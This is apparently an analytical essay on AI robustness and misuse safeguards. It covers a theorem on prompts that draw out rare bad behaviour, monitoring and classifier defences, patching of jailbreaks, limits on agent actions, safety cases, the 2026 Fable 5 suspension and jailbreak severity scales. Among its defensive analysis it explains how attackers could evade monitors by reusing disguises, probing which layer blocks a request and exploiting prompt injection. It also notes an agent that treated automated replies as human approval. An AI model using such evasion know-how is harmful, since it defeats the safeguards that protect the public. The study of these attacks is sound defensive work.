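*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) names shared models as one way that isolated failures could become correlated across essential institutions. It does not claim that this alone would lead to the elimination of humanity, because people might still intervene or recover.

Separately built systems can share flaws too. The ring attack works against KataGo and at least five other strong Go programs. Since the vision transformer was also vulnerable, Tseng and colleagues suspect that the cause is self-play, in which a program learns only from games against itself. Using several programs from different developers would therefore give less protection than their number suggests.

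Differences between the programs would still give some protection. Without further training, the original attacker won only 2.5% of games against the vision transformer and about 3% against two of the other programs. The programs shared a general weakness but did not fail on all the same moves. However, a skilled player on the research team needed only a few games to adapt the attack to one of them, so these differences may slow an attacker more than they stop one.

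An advantage of identical copies is that a single correction can repair them all, and the developer of a hosted model can apply it everywhere at once. This makes shared flaws much less serious when the first few failures are visible and cause little harm, but it does not help if every copy receives the triggering input on the same day.

### Harm that grows with capability

If a new model is used ten times as often and each failure does ten times as much harm, its failure rate must be a hundred times lower to keep the total expected harm the same.

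Robustness may not improve that fast. The FAR.AI essay notes that a leading image classifier with guaranteed robustness reached 84% accuracy on unaltered images in 2022, four years after ordinary classifiers did. A developer who insisted on the guarantee would have had to accept accuracy that was four years behind, and competitors might not have waited. The essay gives a 20% chance that researchers will solve adversarial robustness before AI transforms society, a 45% chance that they will do so afterwards, and a 35% chance that they never will.

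These were subjective estimates from 2023, and "solved" meant that nobody could in practice exploit a system to cause a catastrophe. The problem could still count as solved if an attacker could always trick a system into giving away 10% more in a trade, so even these advocates of greater robustness accept some errors.

More capable systems could also become more robust. The essay acknowledges that many adversarial examples look like gaps in understanding, which better training might close. But AISI found that capability explains only about a tenth of the differences in language models' resistance to attack, which suggests that developers cannot count on greater capability to make systems robust.

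Another objection is that a system with such obvious gaps is not competent enough to cause a catastrophe. The essay largely agrees about the exploited system itself. The main risk it describes is that a flawed helper will train or approve a more capable system that pursues the wrong goal, as in goal misgeneralisation.

The harm from a failure depends on a system's capability, what it can access, and who can stop it. Sienicki and Sienicki call the difference between what AI systems can do and people's capacity to control them a capability-control gap, but say there is no agreed scale for measuring either side. They caution that existing safeguards may remain adequate while the gap widens, and that a constant gap may already be unsafe.

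### Prompts that draw out rare behaviour

A theorem about language models seems to rule out any safe failure rate above zero. Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, conclude that if a model has any chance of showing a behaviour, some prompt can draw it out. They treat the model's distribution over text, P, as a mixture of a badly behaved part and a well-behaved part:

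P = αP₋ + (1 − α)P₊

The weight α is the badly behaved part's share before anyone enters a prompt. Safety training can make it tiny. But a prompt changes the weights, because text that is much more typical of P₋ is evidence that the rest of the text will also come from P₋. The theorem makes these assumptions:

- The share α is greater than zero.
- The two parts stay distinguishable. On average, each new sentence from P₋ adds more than a fixed amount β to the logarithm of the odds in favour of P₋, however long the text already is.
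- The badly behaved part stays bad after any prompt. On a scale from −1 to +1, its average score for the behaviour is never above some negative number γ.

There is then a prompt that brings the whole model's average score below γ + ε, for any small margin ε, with a length in sentences of

(1/β) × (log(1/α) + log(1/ε) + log 4)

Each sentence multiplies the odds of bad behaviour by roughly e^β, so even a very small α does not last long. With ε = 0.01, the formula gives these lengths, rounded up:

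| Initial share of bad behaviour | Sentences if β = 5 | Sentences if β = 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 3 | 1 |
| 1 in a million | 4 | 1 |
| 1 in a billion | 6 | 2 |
| 1 in 10^100 | 48 | 12 |

When β is 5, making the behaviour a million times rarer, from one in a thousand to one in a billion, adds only three sentences to the prompt an attacker needs. Choosing the best of 10,000 responses adds about two more. A standing instruction to behave well lengthens the required prompt in proportion to the instruction's length. In a conversation, the attacker must also write enough to outweigh the model's refusals, which count as evidence for its well-behaved part.

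Wolf and colleagues tested the idea on Llama 2 13B, a chat model from Meta. They trained a copy to express disagreeable attitudes, then prompted the original with the copy's sentences. About three sentences were enough to shift the original's behaviour. From such experiments they estimated that β is 5 to 20 and that α is between about one in 10 trillion and one in 66 million. These values are rough because the retrained copy only approximates a hidden part of the original model.

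The theorem assumes more than that a model has some chance of showing a behaviour. A model that occasionally makes a random slip in otherwise normal text may have no separate, consistently bad part for a prompt to bring out. Even if it has one, the prompt may have to be much longer if that part and the rest of the model become harder to distinguish as the text grows. The theorem also covers only the model's next sentence, so it does not show that a prompt could make an agent complete a long harmful task. Nor does it cover a separate filter that blocks the prompt or the answer.

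For the models it covers, the theorem still allows degrees of robustness. Wolf and colleagues see a "silver lining" in the result that better-aligned models need longer prompts before misbehavior is guaranteed, which suggests that limiting prompt length might help. But the formula gives a sufficient length, so a shorter prompt may also work. Current agents also read contexts of more than 100,000 tokens, so a limit of a few sentences would make them useless.

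Safety training might even cancel its own benefit. In the experiments, β was about five times as large for the chat model as for the version without safety training. If training reduces α from one in 100 to one in a billion but makes β five times as large, the number of sentences needed to give the two parts equal weight, log(1/α)/β, falls by about 10%, even though unprompted bad behaviour becomes 10 million times rarer. Wolf and colleagues only conjecture this effect, but it means that a lower failure rate on ordinary prompts is not enough to show that a model has become harder to attack.

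## What other safeguards can make up for

The theorem by Wolf and colleagues concerns a language model on its own. People usually reach a model through a larger system, which may check their identity and requests, limit what the model can do, and close their accounts. Such a system can be safe enough even if someone can make its model fail, provided the other parts stop the failure from causing harm or make it too hard to repeat.

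### When a robust model is not worth its cost

Raff, Benaroch and Farris (2025) argue in *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* that most companies have no immediate need for robust models. They write mainly about classifiers, such as those that screen loans, emails or card payments. Robust training usually lowers accuracy and, by their estimate, can take 100 to 1,000 times as much computation. In a survey they cite, only 6 of 28 companies were ready to assign staff to it.

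They compare an ordinary model of accuracy A with a robust model of accuracy A − z, where a share p of all inputs are attacks. They assume that every attack fools the ordinary model, while the robust model gets attacks wrong only as often as other inputs. If all errors cost the same and robust training costs nothing extra, the two models do equal harm when

z = pA

If an ordinary model is 95% accurate and 1% of inputs are attacks, a robust model is worth using only if its accuracy is at least 94.05%, or no more than 0.95 percentage points lower. On CIFAR-10, the best adversarially trained model became worth using only once attackers altered about 16% of images, partly because it still failed on half of those.

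The answer changes if attacks do more damage than ordinary errors. If a successful attack costs r times as much, the same assumptions give

z = rpA / (1 − p + rp)

With r = 100 and the other numbers unchanged, a robust model could lose 48 points of accuracy and still break even. Raff and colleagues accept that costs can differ this much, for example when a fraudster moves a loan to a country that will not help recover it. Their case therefore depends on attacks being rare or on companies having cheaper ways to stop them.

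Some researchers argue that many commonly studied attacks are impractical. Someone with full knowledge of a hospital's model and access to its scans could alter an image to change a diagnosis, but could more easily edit the patient's record. In one realistic test, attackers with only partial knowledge of a model succeeded at most 33% of the time, compared with 100% for attackers with full knowledge. To guard against tampering with training data, a company can cryptographically sign each example and its label, which reveals any later change.

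The most realistic threat is an outsider who sends altered inputs to a working model. Raff and colleagues suggest requiring a credit card or access key, adding hand-written rules, and retraining regularly so that old attacks stop working. They also recommend checking a random sample of decisions by hand, which helps a company estimate p. If checkers find no attacks among 3,000 random decisions, the company can be 95% confident, by the 3/N rule, that p is below 0.1%.

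They apply this advice to eight known incidents and demonstrations. In one, criminals used stolen photographs and deepfakes to pass a Chinese tax office's face recognition check and obtained $77 million with false invoices. Registering people in person and giving them a cryptographic key would have been a better remedy than more robust face recognition. In another, text added to malicious files made Cylance's antivirus program treat them as safe. Anyone could buy the program and study it at home, so a more robust model was one of the few workable defences.

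Raff and colleagues make exceptions for governments, banks, companies that have already had data stolen, companies whose models become part of other companies' products, and models that users can take apart. They also expect attacks on models to become more attractive as companies close easier routes.

Their ratings of each threat rest on judgement rather than measured attack rates, and the lack of known attacks may be partly because victims did not notice them. The argument is also weaker for public chatbots. Anyone with an account can try a jailbreak, and many people share them online, so a developer can't assume that p is close to zero.

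### Catching attackers before they finish

Redwood Research's *Managing catastrophic misuse without robust AI*, a 2024 post by Ryan Greenblatt and Buck Shlegeris, considers a chatbot that could help people make biological weapons. The developer would leave biology out of the main model's training data and offer a separate biology model to people who need one. That model would have these protections:

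- Users prove their identity, for example with a passport, so that a banned user cannot easily open another account.
- Several AI monitors look for dangerous requests and attempted jailbreaks. They differ in their training or in which parts of a conversation they see, which makes it harder to fool them all.
- Human experts read the conversations that the monitors rate as most suspicious.
- The developer bans anyone caught misusing the model and reports suspected bioterrorists to the police.

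The developer might charge five times the usual price to cover the cost.

An attacker who wants one forbidden answer needs to succeed only once, but an attacker who needs a hundred answers must avoid detection a hundred times. If the system catches each dangerous query with a probability of only 5%, the chance of catching the attacker by the hundredth query is

1 − 0.95^100 ≈ 99.4%

In this example, the experts have time to read only the most suspicious 0.1% of all queries, so the plan can work even with quite unreliable monitors.

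The chance of catching the attacker falls quickly if the attacker needs fewer queries, from 79% for 30 queries to 40% for ten and 5% for one. Redwood Research doubts that 30 or fewer answers would help a bioterrorist much but acknowledges that experts might disagree. Reviewers must also read the suspicious query before the attacker finishes, so the developer might suspend users while their cases wait for review.

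The formula also assumes the monitors get a new 5% chance of catching the attacker with every query. But an attacker who finds a disguise the monitors never recognise can use it every time. If the monitors always recognise 5% of disguises and never recognise the rest, an attacker who reuses one disguise has a 5% chance of being caught, however many queries they send. Redwood Research expects bans to stop most attackers before they find a reliable disguise. But attackers could practise on a copy of the system built from open models, so it recommends letting teams of biology and AI experts do the same. The safeguards pass if such a team is very likely to be caught within about 50 varied queries.

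Detection also protects less well against a large number of attackers. If 200 people try and each has a 0.6% chance of escaping detection, there is about a 70% chance that at least one succeeds. Redwood Research suggests that if more than three police investigations are open at once, the developer should close the biology model or greatly strengthen its safeguards.

Developers can tolerate more missed queries in cybercrime because criminals would use a model mainly to save labour. The post estimates that limiting damage to under $100 million might require keeping criminal queries below about 100,000, whereas in biology a few hundred could be too many. But a developer can't easily separate hacking from ordinary programming or ask every user of its main product for a passport. Monitoring also reduces users' privacy.

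### Safety classifiers and false positives

A safety classifier can block an answer before the user sees it, so it can also protect against harm that takes only a few queries. The drawbacks are extra computation and false positives. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that an early version of Anthropic's system refused an extra 19 of 5,000 sampled real conversations (0.38%) and added 23.7% to the computation needed to run the model.

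*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a successor that uses less computation. The earlier system checked requests and answers separately, so it could miss an answer in code words that made sense only alongside the request. The new system reads both together. A small classifier screens every exchange and passes about 10% to a classifier three times its size. If the larger one uses 1 unit of computation per exchange, the pair use an average of 0.33 + 0.1, or 0.43 units. The small classifier can raise many false alarms without annoying users, because the exchanges it flags go to the larger classifier instead of being refused.

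The final version uses a simple probe of the model's internal activity for the first check. It needs less than a fortieth of the computation of the team's original combined classifier and flags 0.05% of real traffic. At a billion exchanges a day, it would still flag 500,000 of them daily, most presumably harmless.

In more than 1,700 hours of testing, nobody found a jailbreak that made this system answer all eight test questions in as much detail as an unprotected model. Experts outside the testing programme found universal jailbreaks for an intermediate version, though they needed automated tools and a lot of effort. Jailbreaks can also make a model less useful. Two methods of hiding requests and answers lowered Claude Opus 4's score on a difficult science test from 74% to 32% with one method and 49% with the other.

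False positives become much more common when a classifier covers a whole field. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), the company launched Claude Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked. It expected this to frustrate legitimate users, but it judged that misuse could be catastrophic, and a broad classifier let it release the model for other purposes weeks or months earlier. When the classifier blocks a request, a less capable model, Claude Opus 5, answers instead.

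In August 2026, Anthropic rewrote the classifier's rules and retrained it, which reduced these diversions of biology requests by about 85% in its tests. Questions about symptoms, laboratory results and school biology should now reach Fable 5 more often. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to Opus 5, so biologists cannot yet use Fable 5 for professional research.

The 85% figure measures the reduction in diversions, and the post does not give the rate at which the new, narrower classifier misses dangerous requests. FAR.AI tested Fable 5 in July, before the change, so its results do not show how well the new classifier resists jailbreaks.

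Even a system that understood every request perfectly could not avoid every false positive, because a vaccine researcher and someone making a weapon may need to grow the same virus and may ask the same question. GovAI's *Preventing Harms From AI Misuse* recommends more targeted measures where they are enough, but accepts that blunt restrictions may be worthwhile when the possible harm is severe.

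Vetted access uses information about the person as well as the request. Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program gives life science professionals access to some Claude models with looser biology safeguards. This helps the users most affected by false positives, but they must go through verification, and researchers without a recognised employer may find it harder to qualify. The Chinese tax fraud shows that criminals can pass identity checks with stolen identities. A genuine scientist may also misuse the model, so the developer still needs to monitor verified users.

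### Patching a flaw after someone finds it

A developer that hosts its own model can block a new jailbreak after discovering it. *Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael and colleagues, 2024) tested this with six kinds of jailbreak. Each defence received one successful example of every kind, and a language model wrote 1,000 imitations per kind. The best defence used these examples to retrain a classifier that reads requests.

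On average, retraining reduced the success rate of further attacks of the same kinds by 99.6%. For variants the classifier had not seen, such as Morse code when its examples used other ciphers, the reduction was 93.6%. Across both groups, attacks succeeded about 12% of the time when the classifier trained without the imitations, compared with 1.3% when it trained on all of them. Refusals of harmless requests rose only slightly.

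The researchers chose the variants in advance, so the test does not show how well the patches would survive attackers who study them and respond. It also assumes that the developer can recognise a successful jailbreak afterwards. An attacker can use a new jailbreak for

time to notice it + time to patch it

Peng and colleagues warn that patching jailbreaks may be inadequate if a single answer can cause serious harm. Patching works better when misuse takes many conversations, or when people reveal a jailbreak by trying it on minor requests first.

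Later work supports the need for updates. *AdaptiveGuard* (2025) tested a widely used safety classifier on three unfamiliar kinds of jailbreak. The classifier caught 50% of attempts of one kind, 20% of another, and 12% of the third, which used requests in Base64, a standard way of encoding data as plain characters. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (2026) describes a classifier in commercial use that went through six rounds of updates to cover three new jailbreak techniques and three kinds of harmful content it had not previously addressed.

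*GuardrailAgent* (2026) automates the search for new threats by collecting jailbreak datasets and research papers on a schedule, such as weekly or monthly. With weekly updates, a jailbreak published at a random time would stay usable for three and a half days on average, even if the next update always blocked it. A search of published material also misses any jailbreak that its inventor keeps secret.

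### Limits on what an agent can do

Developers can limit the damage from prompt injection even if they can't stop an agent from following hidden instructions. Suppose a shop's customer service agent can give up to 20 refunds a day, of up to $50 each. If the payment software enforces both limits, a successful attack can't cost the shop more than $1,000 a day in refunds. The system has this worst-case guarantee even if the model has no robustness at all.

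Similar limits can apply to what an agent reads, changes and sends:

| Limit | Damage it prevents | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Read only the current customer's file | Leaks of other customers' data | The agent cannot learn from similar cases |
| Change only a copy until a person approves | Permanent loss of good data | Someone has to review the changes |
| Send messages only to approved addresses | Leaks to strangers | The agent cannot contact anyone new |

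These limits have to be outside the model. If the refund limit appears only in the agent's instructions, an attacker may persuade the agent to ignore it. Software must also check whether a person has approved, since an agent may treat an automated reply as approval, as GPT-6 Astra sometimes did.

Limits on what an agent can do don't stop an attacker from misusing the actions it is still allowed to take. An agent that may send private files to an approved accountant can still send the wrong files. A shop with 1,000 copies of the refund agent could lose $1 million a day if one attack worked on all of them, unless the shop also capped total refunds. Human approval can fail too, because people who must approve hundreds of actions a day may stop reading them carefully.

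Some developers also check each action before the agent carries it out. Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, tested such checks on 1,119 example actions, 560 of which should have been blocked. A set of 174 text-matching rules missed 13.4% of these. On a separate set of actions they were not designed for, the rules missed 52.9% of the actions that should have been blocked. An attacker who knows the rules could write an action that matches none of them, so these checks make harm less frequent but do not cap it the way a spending limit does.

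### The arithmetic of several layers

Defence in depth means using several safeguards in sequence so that one failure alone does not cause harm. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) compares the safeguards to slices of Swiss cheese, where an accident normally happens only if the holes line up. If layer i misses a share m_i of attacks and the layers fail independently, then, as *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) puts it, the share that gets through all n layers is

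m₁ × m₂ × … × mₙ

Three layers that each miss 10% would together miss 0.1%. If the same attacks beat all three, they would together miss 10%, and the second and third layers would add nothing. The middle column of this table shows a case between these extremes, in which 1% of attacks beat every layer and the layers fail independently on the rest:

| Layers, each missing 10% | Independent failures | 1% of attacks beat every layer | Same attacks beat every layer |
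|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 1% | 1.8% | 10% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 1.07% | 10% |
| 4 | 0.01% | 1.01% | 10% |

As layers are added, a small weakness they all share soon accounts for most of the misses. With three layers, it makes the miss rate about eleven times what it would be if the layers failed independently, and a fourth layer hardly helps. Tests have also found that layered safeguards miss more than independent failures would predict. Two of Yang's language-model judges each missed 10.5% of dangerous actions, and together they missed 5.2% instead of the predicted 1.1%. A judge paired with the text-matching rules missed only 1.3%, close to the prediction, which is a reason to combine safeguards that work in different ways.

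These rates describe a fixed set of attacks. A real attacker can search for attacks that beat every layer, and the system's responses may help. Suppose each of three independent layers lets through one disguise in ten. An attacker who has to guess a disguise that beats all three at once needs 1,000 attempts on average. If the system reveals which layer blocked each request, and the attacker can beat the layers separately and then combine the disguises that worked, about 30 attempts are enough. Developers can make this harder by hiding which layer blocked a request and by banning users who keep probing.

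Each layer also adds false positives. Three layers that each block a different 1% of harmless requests would block 3% of them.

### From attack cost to expected misuse

A developer needs more than a measurement such as "seven hours to find a jailbreak" to estimate how much misuse to expect. Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025) show how to get from such a measurement to an estimate in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Theirs concerns novices with less than $30,000 who spend at least two weeks trying to cause large-scale harm.

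Experts first write a set of requests like those a novice would need to make. Testers then try to get answers from the protected model, and the developer records the time E(r) they spend evading safeguards to get r answers. A separate test estimates how much time account bans would add. If a novice makes Q requests a day when nothing blocks them, r requests take r/Q days without safeguards and r/Q + E(r) days with them. The chance of success after r answers stays the same, but the novice reaches it later:

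p_with(r/Q + E(r)) = p_without(r/Q)

Some novices give up before then. If a is the number of attempts a year, D is the damage from each success, and f(t) describes how long people are willing to keep trying, the expected damage is

R = aD ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

The developer calculates R for the protected model and subtracts the damage expected if the model did not exist. The safety case succeeds if the difference is below a chosen threshold.

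In an invented example, 20 people a year attempt an attack. Each has a 5% chance of success if they continue long enough and no chance if they stop earlier:

| Situation | Days needed | Attempts that last that long | Expected successes a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| No model | 180 | 4% | 0.04 |
| Model without safeguards | 30 | 50% | 0.50 |
| Model with safeguards | 90 | 10% | 0.10 |

With safeguards, the model adds 0.06 expected successes a year, compared with 0.46 without them. If each success causes $1 billion of damage, the added risk is $60 million a year instead of $460 million. The safeguards cut the added risk by 87% even though a determined attacker can still get past them.

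This benefit would mostly disappear if a novice obtained a universal jailbreak and could keep using it. The time spent on evasion might fall from 60 days to a few hours, and expected successes would return to nearly 0.5 a year. In Clymer and colleagues' plan, the developer therefore keeps testing after release, watches for jailbreaks on sale, and fixes the safeguards or restricts access within a month if risk is heading above the threshold. In their example simulation, risk took three months to cross the threshold after a universal jailbreak suddenly appeared, because novices still needed time to complete their attacks.

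The argument does not work well when a few answers can cause serious harm, since the developer may have no time to respond. Clymer and colleagues call their calculation a toy model with highly uncertain inputs. They also assume in their simulation that news of a jailbreak does not encourage more people to attempt one.

A safety case also needs a risk threshold, and developers have rarely set clear ones. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, graded the published safety policies of twelve companies. All twelve scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would tolerate, often because they used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without saying how to measure them.

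### Open weights and weaker models

Most of these safeguards depend on the developer running the model. *Thoughts on governing catastrophic AI misuse risk* points out that a developer who releases an open-weight model can no longer monitor its use, limit requests or withdraw access. Redwood Research says that its plan does not help with such models and that developers should not release dangerous ones openly until other defences are strong enough.

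Keeping one model closed does not prevent others from building an equivalent. In a discussion of *Managing catastrophic misuse without robust AIs*, one reader asks how anyone would stop wealthy individuals from training their own dangerous models as the cost falls.

An attacker refused by one company's model can switch to another's, and FAR.AI found Grok 4.5 far easier to jailbreak than Claude Fable 5. Refusal still helps if the alternative is much less capable. In the invented example, if an open model let novices reach the 5% chance in 120 days, the protected model would still be the fastest route at 90 days, and its safeguards would keep expected successes at 0.10 a year. If an open model cut the time to 30 days, expected successes would be 0.50 a year however good the protected model's safeguards were.

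The closed model's developer could make a safety case more easily, because it subtracts the risk that would exist without its model. Each company could then correctly claim to add little risk while the total remained high. Stelling and colleagues found that several companies already measure risk relative to their competitors, and warned that this could weaken standards across the industry. Measures outside the model, such as fixing security flaws in essential infrastructure, can reduce harm whichever model an attacker uses.

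## How developers and governments have judged models with known flaws

Few developers have set clear risk thresholds, so the standards that they and governments apply become clearer when they have to decide whether to allow the use of a model with a known flaw. In June 2026, the US government forced Claude Fable 5 off the market, apparently because of a narrow jailbreak. A few weeks later, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol although testers had found universal jailbreaks. In September, it shelved another model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because of a flaw that did not depend on an attacker.

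### The suspension and return of Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. Both use the same underlying model, which Anthropic considers better at finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities than any other model and all but the most skilled people. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and only a small group of trusted partners in Project Glasswing, a defensive cybersecurity programme, could use it. Fable 5 was open to the public, with filters so strict that Understanding AI called it "the most locked-down public model we've ever seen". Anthropic also required customers to let it keep their data for 30 days so that it could investigate jailbreaks.

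Researchers at Amazon then found a way to prompt Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities. In one case it also wrote code showing how to exploit the vulnerability. On 12 June, three days after the release, the US government imposed export controls that barred foreign nationals inside or outside the United States from using either model. The order also covered Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

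According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the government approved the use of Mythos 5 by a set of US organisations on 26 June. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 became available again the next day. Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, therefore returned first, but only for selected users, so the decision depended on who would have access as well as on how robust each model was.

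Fable 5 returned with a new safety classifier, which Anthropic says blocks Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases. An older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers the blocked requests. In the remaining cases, according to Anthropic, Fable 5 may give information that is too vague to help an attacker. The new classifier also blocks more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging, though Anthropic did not give a rate in its announcement.

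The 99% figure applies to one known technique, so it is a poor guide to how the classifier would handle a different one. Even with the known technique, an attacker who kept retrying might eventually get past the classifier, unless Anthropic closed the account first.

### What the government said and what Anthropic inferred

The public has learned the government's reasons mainly from Anthropic, the company the government acted against. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, published on the day of the order, reports that the government's letter cited national security authorities but gave no specific details of the concern. Anthropic wrote that its "understanding" was that officials believed they had learned of a jailbreak. It said that officials had given it only verbal evidence, and that it had reviewed a report it believed was the basis for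 the order. On 30 June, after two weeks of work with the government and Amazon, Anthropic stated as fact that the order was connected to Amazon's report.

Anthropic objected that a narrow potential jailbreak should not lead to the recall of a model used by hundreds of millions of people. It added that applying the same standard to every company would essentially halt new releases of leading models. If the standard was that a model must have no jailbreaks, Anthropic was probably right, since Davies reports that AISI has jailbroken every leading system it has tested.

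But Anthropic inferred both the standard and the reason. Officials may have thought a bypass mattered more on a model with Mythos-level hacking abilities than on a weaker one. In that case, their standard would not have affected most other releases. They may also have wanted to stop access only until they knew how serious the flaw was. Fable 5's eventual return fits either explanation, but it does not fit a demand for full robustness, because Anthropic was still saying publicly that it expected people to find more jailbreaks.

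Anthropic's description of the flaw also changed between its two accounts. On 12 June, it mentioned a small number of known, minor vulnerabilities and described the technique as essentially asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix any flaws. On 30 June, it also mentioned code for exploiting a vulnerability. In Anthropic's tests, several less capable models found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tried could write the same exploit, including Claude Haiku 4.5, a small and much weaker model.

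These tests are good evidence that the outputs in Amazon's report gave attackers little they could not get elsewhere, but weaker evidence about what else the technique could have produced. Anthropic called the behaviour routine defensive work in a borderline area, yet its list of activities that Fable 5's classifiers should block includes developing exploits. A short demonstration of a known flaw is much less dangerous than a working attack on a new one, but the technique still got the model to do something close to what the classifiers were meant to prevent.

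Independent evidence about Fable 5's safeguards is limited. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Department of Commerce, tested them before and after the change, and Anthropic says CAISI agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. Anthropic also says that government bodies, AISI and private organisations helped to attack the model for thousands of hours before launch without finding a universal jailbreak. FAR.AI's July test, described in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, also found none, but it counted only universal jailbreaks, so it has little bearing on narrow ones like Amazon's.

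### The safety margin

Anthropic sorts cybersecurity requests into four categories. It tries to block prohibited uses, such as making ransomware, and high-risk dual-use requests, which could help both attackers and defenders, such as developing exploits. It would like to allow many low-risk dual-use requests, such as finding flaws that other tools can already find, and all benign uses, such as debugging. In practice, its classifiers also block many low-risk requests and some benign ones. Anthropic calls this deliberate overblocking a safety margin.

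An invented example shows how a margin makes jailbreaks less useful. A classifier gives each request a danger score from 0 to 100, and seriously harmful requests normally score at least 60. If the developer blocks everything above 59, a disguise that lowers the score by a few points can get some harmful requests through. Blocking everything above 20 means the disguise has to lower the score by about 40 points. A disguise that lowers it by 15 would then only get through requests that originally scored between 21 and 35, which are mostly harmless.

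Anthropic divides jailbreaks according to how far they get:

- A minor jailbreak unblocks requests in the safety margin, or sometimes ambiguous ones, but none of the clearly harmful behaviour.
- A narrow harmful jailbreak unblocks a specific harmful behaviour.
- A universal jailbreak unblocks a whole class of harmful behaviours.

At the end of June, Anthropic considered every reported jailbreak of Fable 5 minor. It also rated narrow harmful jailbreaks as typically low to moderate in severity, because they limit what an attacker can do. That is reasonable when an attack takes many different steps, but a single answer could do great damage if it revealed an unknown flaw in software that millions of people use.

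The margin resembles the guaranteed radius in randomised smoothing, since both require an attacker to move an input some distance before anything harmful happens. A theorem guarantees the radius in smoothing, but nobody can prove a limit on how much a clever wording lowers a classifier's score. A wider margin therefore makes a successful attack harder to find but does not rule one out.

A wider margin blocks more harmless requests from ordinary users. Suppose the classifier in the example receives a million requests a day, 100 of them harmful. With the limit at 59, it misses 10 harmful requests and blocks 1,000 harmless ones. With the limit at 20, it misses 1 and blocks 20,000. The lower limit therefore blocks about 2,100 more harmless requests for each additional harmful one it stops. This could be worthwhile if each harmful request were a step towards an attack on a power grid, but hardly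 if other models would give the same help without a jailbreak.

Anthropic gave Fable 5 a larger margin than any of its earlier models. The classifier it added in July made Fable 5 refuse more harmless coding requests, while the August update to the biology safeguards reduced overblocking in that field. A developer can therefore change the margin after release as it learns about attacks and about the users it is turning away.

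### Anthropic's severity scale

In July 2026, Anthropic published an early draft of a scale for rating cyber jailbreaks, which it was developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* argues that when nobody can fully solve a type of security problem, organisations need a standard way to describe severity so that they can decide what to fix first. Software engineers use the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) for this. Without an equivalent for jailbreaks, officials and developers can agree that a model has a flaw but have no shared way to discuss whether it justifies a suspension.

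Anthropic's Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale has five levels: none (CJS-0), low (CJS-1), medium (CJS-2), high (CJS-3) and critical (CJS-4). Each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. The rating depends on four axes:

- **Capability gain:** how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools and information already available
- **Breadth:** how many different targets, tasks or types of attack the same technique works on
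- **Ease of weaponisation:** how little effort and skill someone who knows the technique needs to turn it into a working attack
- **Discoverability:** how easily an attacker can obtain the technique

An assessor first scores the jailbreak's capability gain. If the score is zero, the assessor stops and rates the jailbreak CJS-0. The top score, 4, is for a jailbreak that produces expert-level work or makes experts much faster, with severe consequences if misused. Unreliable output lowers the score, because an attacker who must sort good answers from bad ones still needs expertise.

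If the first score is above zero, the assessor adds the scores on all four axes to get a provisional level, which the assessor can then raise but not lower. Anthropic gives three reasons to raise it as examples: a single output is dangerous enough to need a response, the developer cannot fix the flaw soon, or the jailbreak becomes much worse when combined with another. The first reason is needed because the total can understate the danger of a narrow technique. A technique that works on only one vulnerability scores zero for breadth, even if that vulnerability could bring down half the internet.

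Anthropic illustrates the scale with Log4Shell, a vulnerability in widely used logging software. The flaw, which became public in December 2021, let attackers run their own code on other people's servers. If a jailbreak had led a model to find it that month, when no other tool or model could, the capability gain would have been large, so the assessor would have gone on to the other axes. A novel and critical flaw in widely deployed software is also one of the listed reasons for raising the final level.

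The same jailbreak would be rated CJS-0 if it led a model to find Log4Shell today. The attacker would gain nothing, because everyone in the field knows about the flaw and every scanner detects it. The other three axes would no longer matter, so even a public technique that worked on the first attempt would get the same rating. The rating differs only because the tools available to everyone else have changed, since the model does the same thing in both cases.

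Amazon's bypass would apparently also rate CJS-0 under this rule, because Anthropic found that other public models could produce everything in the report, which implies a capability gain of zero. A flaw that led the government to stop access to the model would thus have received the lowest rating on the scale that the model's developer drafted a few weeks later. This may mean that the government overreacted, that the scale is too lenient, or that the government was worried about more than the outputs in the report.

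### The Frontier Model Forum's framework

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose founders are Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, released version 1.0 of its Jailbreak Rating Framework in November 2026. Its four dimensions closely match Anthropic's axes, but each runs from 0 to 3. Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* describes the two ends of each:

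| Dimension | Score of 0 | Score of 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | No better than existing models or tools | Attacks like those of a model without safeguards |
| Capability scope | Works for one action or target only | Works for at least two unrelated kinds of attack without a redesign |
| Ease of deployment | Needs experts to steer it | Lets a novice automate an attack with little effort |
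| Ease of discovery | Needs heavy spending, privileged access or specialised infrastructure | Anyone can look it up |

The first two dimensions measure severity and the last two measure likelihood. The framework adds the two parts to reach a final rating between low and critical. Adding scores alone could give odd results. A public, broad and easy jailbreak with a capability gain of 1 would score 10 out of 12, while a narrow one that was difficult to use and hard to find would score only 3, even with the maximum gain of 3.

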